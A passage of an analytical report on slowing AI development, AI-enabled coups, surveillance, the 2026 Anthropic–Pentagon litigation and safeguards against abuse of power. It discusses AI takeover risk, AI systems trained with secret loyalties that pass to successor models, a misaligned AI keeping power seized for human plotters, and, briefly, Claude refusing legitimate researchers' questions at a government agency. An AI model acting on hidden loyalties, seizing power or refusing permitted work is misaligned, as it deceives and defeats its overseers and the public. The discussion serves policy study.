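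Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, over three nights in November 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, previously led alignment research at OpenAI, and was head of safety at CAISI. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. His argument for slowing down runs as follows:

1. AI could soon automate much of AI research, and might then go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within months.
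2. Developers will probably want to slow down at some point in the next year or two.
3. Slowing down at that point would be costly and might fail, because companies cannot yet protect their models or reliably notice when control is slipping.
4. They should therefore slow down now, until they have what they need to slow down later.

By slowing down, he means "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models". He does not mean giving up AI.

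In *Paul Christiano*, an interview recorded around the same time (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimated that at the current pace there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He said in his first lecture that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He also said that any such number is a subjective opinion, since there is no model or set of similar past events to base it on.

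The third step depends largely on preventing theft. If a company stopped using a dangerous model and a rival state stole it, the company would face a competitor with the same abilities and perhaps less caution. Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that an adversary obtains important AI technology and the United States then decides further development is unsafe. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that a company could hardly protect a model running in cloud data centres around the world from a determined state. A model used only inside the company would be easier to protect.

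Slowing AI development delays the harm while work on the defences continues. If a dangerous model is 12 months away at the normal pace and securing the companies takes 18 months, the model arrives six months too early. Halving the pace means the model takes 24 months, so the companies are ready six months before it arrives.

Christiano relies on today's means of slowing AI development for now, but says they are too weak for later. These positions are consistent if slowing down gets harder as models improve. Current models are less dangerous if stolen, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused some of their work for weeks. A slowdown long enough to improve security would be much more demanding than those pauses.

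Slowing down could also cause American companies to lose their lead. If they worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continued at full speed, they would lose six months, which is their whole lead by Amodei's lower estimate. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices, including a slower pace, could make the risks very small.

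Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland thinks a pause helps to build the capacity for an agreement, whereas Christiano mainly wants to make companies and governments better able to stop.

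### Would early rules fit the technology?

Rules written before a danger appears may target the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so in 20 months models ten times the size of today's may be at the frontier. A fixed threshold would then cover many models that are no longer exceptional. It could also miss dangerous ones. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations today would take about 0.6 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a model could have it and still fall below the threshold.

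This is a good argument against fixing the numbers in advance, but a weaker one against training inspectors or recording where chips are, because both would be useful under many different rules. A chip register would lose much of its value, though, if developers learned to train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that too little regulation would be far worse than too much, and that a badly designed rule would usually slow AI down by accident. She also thinks people would be unlikely to leave something as valuable as AI unused for an extremely long time. Her comparison depends on the danger being as great as she believes. A bad rule might also delay defenders more than attackers or push developers to hide their work.

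### Would governments use powers held in reserve?

Preparing a power in advance makes it easier to use, even when it isn't needed. If officials already had a list of every large cluster and the legal authority to suspend training, they might suspend it after a minor incident. But the Mythos ban shows that unprepared governments also overreact. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that without evaluations, standards and other defences, a crackdown may look like the only option. A government that can inspect one data centre or delay one release has less reason to ban a model worldwide.

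The capacities also differ in how tempting and how dangerous they are. Incident reports and evaluators mostly give officials information. An off-switch in every AI chip would let whoever controlled it shut down hospitals and banks that depend on AI, so the argument for preparing early does not apply equally to all of them.

### Would a crisis supply the missing will?

One objection to preparing early is that governments may act once the danger is undeniable. Patel (2026) raises a version of this objection when introducing a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, saying that people "still won't understand what's at stake" if development pauses now. A pause that came too early might lose public support before it was most needed.

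Bostrom points to nuclear disarmament, which stayed limited even though both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. He thinks a greater danger might have forced an agreement, but that this possibility is a shaky basis for civilization's survival.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly supports the other side. Within a year, the superpowers had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the crisis helped them agree only on the tests they were ready to verify. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

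Measures that governments adopt in a panic may also be more dangerous than those they prepare calmly. Bostrom argues that a careful, well-intentioned surveillance project could lower the risk of tyranny by making a hasty one unnecessary. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis in which a government rushes to build a surveillance system, and one in ten rushed systems ends in tyranny. Waiting then carries a 3 per cent risk of tyranny. An early system with a 2 per cent risk would be safer if it fully replaced the rushed one. But if the government responded to the crisis by removing the early system's safeguards and expanding it just as recklessly, the total risk would be about 5 per cent.

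## How the remedies can concentrate power

Every remedy for a civilizational vulnerability could help concentrate power, shifting control over a society or the world to a few people or institutions that others can no longer check. A government can build a system carefully and with good intentions, then lose an election to someone who wants to abuse it. AI increases this danger because it could end rulers' need for other people's help, which is one of the oldest checks on their power.

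### Why rulers need other people

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants, together about one in 60 of the country's roughly 16 million people. The government depended on them to keep reporting, and on police and soldiers to use force. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces did not shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. In the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, the plotters held the nuclear briefcases but gave up within three days, partly because elite units would not storm the Russian parliament.

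Suppose seizing power takes 100 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order. The chance that all of them obey is 0.6 per cent. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the chance that the other five all obey is 77 per cent. A real coup can survive a few refusals. People also often wait to see what others do, so they tend to obey together or refuse together. The need for human helpers is therefore an unreliable check on power, and Hitler and Stalin both found enough helpers for mass murder.

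Copies of an AI model would be even less independent than soldiers, because they share the same training. A million copies might refuse an illegal order at once if developers trained the model to refuse such orders, but none would refuse if developers trained it to obey one person.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The likeliest plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and the danger extends to established democracies. The report identifies three risk factors:

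1. *Singular loyalties.* An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey only its leader. A president with such a workforce would not need to persuade generals or civil servants.
2. *Secret loyalties.* Somebody trains a system to serve them while it appears to serve its owner. If that system helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
3. *Exclusive access.* A few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's, perhaps before outsiders know it exists.

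In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. In a military coup, plotters take over AI systems in the existing armed forces. With "self-built hard power", a private group creates its own AI-controlled force. In autocratization, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks and balances on the office.

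Autocratization probably needs the least new technology, since an elected leader already has legal authority, a budget and a police force. A private army would need factories and weapons, which are hard to hide. A military coup falls between the two, and would get easier as armies gave AI control of more weapons. Nobody has yet carried out a coup using AI, so the analysis relies on reasoning about systems that developers have not yet built. The first risk factor is still easy to believe, because most buyers want a machine that obeys its user.

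A human coup could also lead to a takeover by AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. Alignment research would remove that danger, but it would also give the plotters a more dependable tool.

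### What each remedy adds

| Remedy | What its holder gains | Check that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Stronger AI than other people have | Rivals with comparable systems |
| Stabilization by a dominant state | The ability to overrule every other state | Foreign competitors and places of refuge |
| A halt | Authority over chips and research | Competing projects, if the enforcer cheats |
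| Surveillance | Knowledge of who its opponents are | Opponents' ability to organize in secret |

Restricted access lowers the risk of a Type-1 attack, but it can raise the risk of a coup. If a thousand organizations have equally good cyber tools, one that attacks the government faces defenders who are just as well equipped, but if only one organization has them, perhaps nobody can stop it. Davidson and colleagues list cyber offence among the skills for seizing power, and Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to this capability in 2026.

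Those restrictions left the tools with many organizations, including competing companies and the US government, which is much safer than leaving them with one. But a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally. The months before a release, when only the developer's staff have a new system, may therefore be the most dangerous.

Bostrom suggests that a dominant state could impose peace on a world with a Type-2a vulnerability. But a state that controlled the whole world would be free of the limits that other states now place on what rulers can do to their own people. Today, dissidents can flee abroad and publish from there, citizens can compare their lives with those of people in neighbouring countries, and a government that ruins its economy falls behind its military rivals.

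A halt that everybody obeyed would make an AI-enabled coup less likely, since nobody would build the systems a coup needs, but an enforcer could exempt itself. If the United States or China, which would lead the coalition in MIRI's draft treaty, secretly continued at a tenth of the normal pace, after ten years it would be ahead by a year of normal progress, and the treaty would bar its rivals from catching up. The draft also includes the possibility that the halt ends with a single cautious project. Worldwide monitoring could make that project safer, but whoever controlled it would have exclusive access to the most powerful AI ever built.

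### Surveillance that finds opponents

Surveillance is much better at finding political opponents than at finding people who want to destroy a city, because opponents are far more common. When the hypothetical system described earlier searched for one plotter in a million people, only about 1 per cent of those it flagged were guilty. If 10 per cent of a population opposed the government and the system searched for them just as accurately, more than 99.9 per cent of those it flagged would be opponents.

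Political opinions may be harder to recognize than bomb-making, so the real error rate could be higher. But a dictator can tolerate many errors, since arresting a few innocent people also frightens others. A system that is too inaccurate to prevent a Type-1 catastrophe could still keep a dictator in power.

Bostrom acknowledges that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if its builders never intend to use it that way. A new ruler who inherited the High-tech Panopticon could just change what it searches for, whereas recruiting a secret police force from nothing would take years and many people would notice.

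China provides the best evidence that AI surveillance can suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used news data to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in their area, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

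Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because places with more unrest also bought more of the technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied the effects of weather that makes people more likely to protest, whatever the police have bought. This weather led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than in areas that had not.

This is good evidence of an effect, though not proof. Areas that bought more cameras may also have tightened policing in other ways, and news reports miss some protests. The results concern protest, so they do not show whether people became happier with the government. China was also an autocracy before it bought the cameras, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI could turn a democracy into one.

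Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the industry. Companies that won facial-recognition contracts developed about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. A government that buys surveillance technology can thus improve the technology it is able to buy next.

Some of the same features appear in democracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six AI systems through ten stages, from the original idea to their present use:

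- Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States;
- vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom;
- SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands;
- Lavender in Israel;
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China;
- Sfera in Russia.

They found features that help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the two to differ greatly. Governments used administrative data for policing and political punishment, regulation failed to deter misuse, staff ignored the rules meant to keep humans in charge, and some systems recorded traits that identified vulnerable groups.

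Centralized surveillance systems often escaped formal oversight because they belonged to security or military bodies, while fragmented ones escaped it because so many organizations were involved that none was clearly responsible. Dividing a system among several agencies therefore does not by itself make it accountable.

Six cases cannot show how common any of this is. Sania and colleagues also chose only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so they could not find out how many other government AI systems are harmless. A feature found in two countries may also do more damage in one than in the other, because a British court or newspaper can challenge the police in ways that would be impossible in Xinjiang.

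### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over whether a supplier may stop the government from using its AI for particular purposes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the department asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

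In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy, without a warrant, records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current models were not reliable enough, and that without proper oversight such weapons would lack the judgment of trained troops.

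The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). He said the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department.

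Each side had reason to fear the other's power. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If AI replaced much of the army, a company that could withdraw its model would have a say in every war. An army also cannot safely depend on a supplier that might stop work during a battle. Anthropic said that military decisions belonged to the government and that it had never objected to a particular operation.

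But "lawful" is a weak limit if the government decides what the law allows. Mass surveillance might be illegal in Parnell's sense while the large-scale analysis of purchased data that Amodei described remains legal. Toropin and O'Brien note that Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025 without explanation, and said he wanted lawyers who did not try to be "roadblocks". A government needs the cooperation of military lawyers, among others, so replacing them matters even before AI replaces anyone.

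Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than the argument over them suggested. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model. Other companies were also willing to supply the new military network, and when several suppliers can do a job, one company's refusal changes little unless the others refuse too.

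Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and Amodei publicly refused the day before. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March the department formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

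| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | A defence procurement law about risks from an "adversary" | A supply chain security law about risks from "any person" |
| Did the risk require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | The department won, 2–1 |

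The California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found that the wider penalties were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The government had abandoned its claim that the company could interfere with the model after delivery. It had also kept negotiating with the company, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

The Washington judges gave more weight to the danger that a model's limits could cause military operations to fail. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. One piece of evidence was that Claude had refused researchers' questions at a government agency. According to the California court, the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was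 using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, argues that the ruling could reach far beyond AI, for example to a cloud company that says it will cut off service if the government does not pay.

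The department can therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while the California order still blocks the broader measures. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

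If the Washington ruling stands, a supplier that wants to prevent abuse will have to risk losing defence business throughout the supply chain. Under the ruling, a model's tendency to refuse orders also counts as a danger. That is understandable when a refusal could get soldiers killed, but AI threatens to remove the check that soldiers and officials provide when they refuse orders. Neither government officials nor companies have yet explained how a military AI could be dependable in battle and still refuse to take part in a coup.

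### Could a lasting tyranny be as bad as the disaster?

Bostrom's inequality compares the devastation that governance prevents with the harm that governance might cause. Suppose a remedy prevents devastation in 10 per cent of possible futures and leads to a lasting tyranny in 2 per cent. The remedy is worth adopting only if the tyranny is less than five times as bad as the devastation.

How bad the tyranny is depends largely on how long it lasts. Past tyrannies have ended, but *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, considers what might make one permanent. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments have had two main weaknesses. The first is succession, because a fanatical leader eventually dies and the next may be less committed, as happened after Stalin and Mao. The second is the outside world, whose wealth and freedom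 undermine the rulers' claims.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. These are guesses, as he admits, and a world government designed to prevent wars might be nothing like the one he fears. Even so, the gap between them reflects how much his argument depends on keeping some countries outside any tyrant's control, which full stabilization by a dominant state would prevent.

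AI could remove the other weakness as well. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is called lock-in. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The founders store a detailed description of their goals digitally, perhaps as an AI system that understands them.
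2. The institution keeps many copies and corrects any that change. If each of a thousand copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, the chance of losing more than half of them at once would be practically zero.
3. AI systems carry out the goals, so no ageing leader has to find a successor.
4. The institution is powerful enough to defeat any rival or rebellion.

The third step requires AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, which developers do not yet know how to build. The fourth requires a world without serious competitors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be technically feasible, which does not mean it is likely. The locked-in goals could also be good. For example, a locked-in constitution might firmly protect freedom, though it would also preserve its founders' mistakes.

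A population can recover from devastation at Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold, as Europe did from the Black Death, which killed a far larger share. Locked-in tyranny could harm every later generation, so a person who cares about future people may consider it much worse than devastation. Someone who cares only about people alive today would give that later harm no weight. Comparing tyranny with extinction is harder, because the answer depends on whether life under the tyranny would be worth living. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

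Bostrom counts a permanent blighting of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. He also counts institutional designs as technologies, so a reliable method of permanent tyranny could itself be a black ball, and a government might develop it while trying to protect the world from another black ball.

### Acting in humanity's name

In *Existential Security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry criticize the goal of existential security, meaning lasting protection from threats to humanity's survival. They draw on research into how political leaders can justify measures that people would otherwise reject by persuading them that survival is at stake. Humanity has no police or army of its own, so existing states and their security services would act in its name, which could spread their power worldwide.

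This criticism concerns how people may use an argument, so it does not show that the danger is imaginary. A pathogen could kill billions even if a government had used the threat as an excuse. But the criticism is a good reason to expect that a surveillance system designed only to prevent mass murder would be put to other uses, and therefore to raise estimates of the disadvantages that Bostrom calls well known.

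Bostrom replies to such concerns that his argument is only one consideration among several, and that its implications "by no means settle" whether more surveillance or a more unified world order would be desirable. This answers the charge that his article is a plan for world government, but it is a weaker answer to Hobson and Corry, because a government looking for a justification can quote the argument and leave out the qualifications.

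His other reply is that inaction may lead to something worse, if a frightened government builds a surveillance system in a hurry after a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the risk of tyranny was 3 per cent from waiting and 2 per cent from building early. But the 2 per cent counted the risk only once, and each new government could abuse a permanent system. If the risk were 0.2 per cent a year, the total would pass 3 per cent after about 16 years and reach about 6 per cent after 30. The case for building early is therefore strongest when the crisis is likely soon, and it weakens the longer the system stands ready without one.

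## Designing the remedies to limit abuse

A surveillance system kept ready for decades will probably outlast the government that built it, so its designers have to plan for rulers they would not trust. A good test of any safeguard is whether it would still work if a government changed the law that limits the system, or declared an emergency and suspended that law.

### Structured transparency

Bostrom suggests reducing the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" through structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for the task. He thinks such a system might be very effective yet somewhat resistant to misuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

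*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sniffer dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. Most inspections reveal much more, and anyone appointed to watch the inspectors could also misuse what they see. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can ease this problem by letting auditors check a fact about data they cannot read.

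### A worked example: screening DNA orders

A service could check DNA orders for dangerous sequences while showing its operators only whether an order matches a list of hazards. Investigators would learn the customer's name only if several independent bodies agreed. Engineers have built both safeguards, but in separate systems.

The first half exists in SecureDNA, a free service that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

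1. Software at the DNA company cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 base pairs long.
2. It converts each piece *x* into a number *M*(*x*), then disguises the number by raising it to a random secret power *β*.
3. Separate computers called keyservers raise the disguised number to the power *k*, a secret key, without being able to tell what *x* is.
4. The company's software reverses *β*, which leaves *M*(*x*)ᵏ.
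5. A database compares the result with a list of hazards that have gone through the same process, and the company gets an answer: accept, flag or deny.

The key is necessary because the pieces are so short. Without it, someone could run every likely piece through *M* and work out both the orders and the hazard list.

Shamir secret sharing splits *k* among several keyservers so that, for example, any three of five can do the calculation together, but two can't find out anything about the key. Here the key is the point where a parabola crosses an axis, and each server holds a different point on the curve. It takes three points to determine the parabola, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. The servers also change their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them at about the same time.

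If each server had an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a hostile government's control, the chance of losing at least three would be about 0.9 per cent. But if three were in the same country, one order from its government might be enough to take control of all three.

These tools are cheap to run. The prototype could screen 10 billion base pairs a year for about $8,000. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for five years. When they tested the system on 67 million base pairs from real orders, it denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, each closely related to a listed hazard. The developers ran these tests themselves, but on orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China. Laboratories with permission to work on a pathogen can attach a digital exemption to their orders.

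*Seldom* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2024) describes a procedure for revealing a user's identity by vote in an anonymity network, which hides who is visiting a website. The network stores each user's identity in encrypted form. Police who see suspicious traffic must justify a request to a consortium, whose members vote on it. If enough members agree, they jointly decrypt the identity, and only the police see the result. The public can see immediately that police have made a request, and can read the details later. SecureDNA has no such procedure for revealing its customers.

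The decryption took about 33 seconds of computing with 75 members taking part, far less than the hours or days people would need to reach a decision. Storing two years of encrypted identities for an anonymity network the size of Tor, the most widely used, would take about 636 terabytes. Wagner and colleagues tested a prototype on a single server, so nobody knows how a real consortium would behave under pressure.

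A DNA service could attach an encrypted identity to each order in the same way. The encryption could hide the customer from the screening service, but the seller would still need a delivery address, which a government could demand.

Good cryptography also does not make a whole system secure. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that the servers could not verify which company they were dealing with. A corrupt server could therefore impersonate a company and get around limits that protect the hazard list. The paper rated the risk as low, and the developers fixed the flaw in version 1.1.0. A more basic weakness is that the foundation issues the system's root certificates and releases its software. A government that controlled the foundation might be able to change the system without breaking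 the key.

The designers of the hazard list want nobody to be able to read it in full, since it could help an attacker, but this also makes it hard to confirm that every entry is a hazard. A false entry would do limited harm in DNA screening, but in a system that scanned private messages, it could be an opposition slogan. Wagner and colleagues cite research on a similar weakness in software that searches people's devices for illegal images. Someone can plant an image that looks illegal to a human reviewer but makes the software search for something else.

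### Legal and institutional limits

A law could restrict surveillance to acts that nearly everyone opposes, such as making a pandemic pathogen, but a later government could broaden the law. Technical limits are harder to change. SecureDNA screens DNA synthesis orders for dangerous sequences, so it could not detect political opinions even if the law allowed it. The cameras and microphones of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could be used to monitor people's political opinions as well as to catch someone making a pathogen.

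Split authorization means that no one office can use a power alone. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes a version for locked phones and other devices. Police would need approval from a group of custodians to identify and locate a second group, the delegates. Some of the delegates would then have to help unlock the device. This is manageable for a murder investigation but would be very laborious for a million phones. However, a ruler could replace the custodians or pass a law compelling them to cooperate. In December 2018, Australia passed laws to compel technology companies to give the authorities access to encrypted communications.

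Putting some key holders abroad would make them harder to coerce, but foreign governments could then block a legitimate investigation. Wagner and colleagues expect honest members of the consortium to delete their shares of the key if a government takeover is imminent. Deletion would protect records already collected, but it would not stop the new government from building another system.

Safeguards that take time are harder to keep in an emergency. American law lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before a court does, but the government must apply to the court within seven days. An exception like this preserves the court's check on the government as long as the court can refuse the application and the government obeys its decision.

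Independent auditors can discover abuse, but a new law could keep them out or make their findings secret. A public log that updates automatically is harder to suppress, especially if organizations in several countries hold copies. In the design by Wagner and colleagues, people would notice a surge in requests during an emergency before they learned the reasons for it. They would still need a court, a legislature or an election to stop it.

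An expiry date ends a power unless the legislature renews it, so it is useful only while legislators are free to vote against renewal. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Another, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in 2020 after several renewals. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet pass laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. The Reichstag, by then under Nazi control, renewed it twice, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

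### Wider access as a check

Restricted AI models give their holders an advantage over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing these capabilities with several independent parties and protecting the models even against the developer's senior executives. A court could use a restricted model to examine the government's surveillance software, a legislature could check official claims about military AI, and an opposition party could protect its computers from the security services.

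In their 2026 access programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI chose recipients mainly for their security work and did not aim to balance political power. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that such programmes divide organizations into AI "haves and have-nots" and make it hard for outsiders to check what developers say about their models.

Giving more organizations a copy of the model also makes leaks more likely. If each organization had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking its copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with ten organizations and 39 per cent with 50. Hosted access mostly avoids this risk because the weights stay with the developer. But a government could order the developer to cut off the opposition, just as the US government stopped all access to Mythos in June 2026. An opposition party with its own copy of the weights could keep using the model despite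 such an order, but so could a terrorist who stole that copy.

### Defensive and decentralized technology

In a 2023 essay, Buterin proposed d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence, decentralization and democracy, among other things. It starts from the idea that some technologies protect people without giving anyone power over them. Examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, secure software and encryption. A government could not turn an air filter into a tool of repression by changing the law, and people who already had filters would still be protected during an emergency.

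Ee and Kraprayoon propose a similar approach to cybersecurity, called differential access. They want to give defenders a greater advantage over attackers by promoting tools that favour defence, such as automatic patching. One American programme, UPGRADE, is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and fix flaws in hospital systems. Such tools need more central coordination than Buterin's approach suggests, since many hospitals could not install them without help.

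Both proposals assume that defence can keep up with attack if enough people invest in it. This is plausible for software, where defenders can fix their own code, and perhaps for some pathogens. It fails for "easy nukes", because no filter or patch can protect a city from a nuclear bomb. Decentralization can also protect plotters. Reason's 2026 opinion piece *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* quotes Edward Snowden's advice to build systems without "a head that the state can point a gun at". The design that keeps such a system safe from a tyrant also prevents a legitimate government from using it to stop an attack.

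In 2025 Buterin also proposed a more centralized measure for emergencies, which would require large AI chips to get fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not shut down one country's computers and spare another's. This would make selective abuse harder, but any one of the three bodies could still halt advanced computing worldwide.

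### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, it could also take over their role of refusing illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. The proposal builds on the law of agency, under which people who act for someone else still have their own duty to obey the law (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

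An article in Lawfare contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal only to their users and do not fear punishment. It considers a scenario from a Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a political rival. The team would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune from prosecution, but an AI henchman would carry out the order.

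The advantage of having AI follow law instead of ethics is that people can look up what the law requires. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* points out that law comes from a small set of recognized sources and that courts can settle disputes about its meaning. But rulers can change the law. A reader's comment on the forum post *Law-Following AI 3* argues that a law-following AI would have handed Jews over to the Nazis in the 1940s because the law required it. Law-following AI could therefore obstruct a military coup, but would do much less against an elected leader who dismantles democracy by passing laws.

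OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon has the same weakness. It lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", according to Reason. It forbids their use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. Where only policy requires it, the Pentagon could remove the limit by rewriting that policy.

Developers could instead train a model to refuse certain orders, such as to fire on peaceful protesters, whatever the law says. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, and does not prove that Claude would refuse in a real crisis. This approach also gives a private company a say in what counts as legitimate.

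Both approaches depend on who controls training. A government that has the weights could train the refusals out of a model, or commission another model without them. Outside auditors could test for this, if the government let them. In an emergency, a model may also have to act before a court has ruled on whether a decree is valid. Refusing by default could hold up a genuine defence. But if the model obeys by default, plotters could get its help just by declaring an emergency.

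### Safeguards against a determined ruler

| Safeguard | Government changes the law | Emergency suspends the law | Effect on a determined ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal scope | Fails | Fails | Raises the political cost |
| Technology that can detect only one danger | Holds | Holds | Delays abuse until a broader system is ready |
| Split authorization within one country | Fails if the ruler can replace or compel the key holders | Fails if the ruler can bypass them | Raises the cost |
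| Split authorization across countries | Holds while enough foreign key holders refuse | Holds, but may block legitimate use | Can protect existing records |
| Independent audit | Fails if findings become secret | May reveal a surge in use | Makes abuse more visible |
| Expiry date | Fails if legislators obey the ruler | Fails if the ruler can extend it by decree | Raises the cost |
| Hosted AI access for the opposition | Fails | Fails | Raises the cost until the ruler cuts it off |
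| Defensive equipment people already own | Mostly holds | Holds | Survives, but protects only against some attacks |
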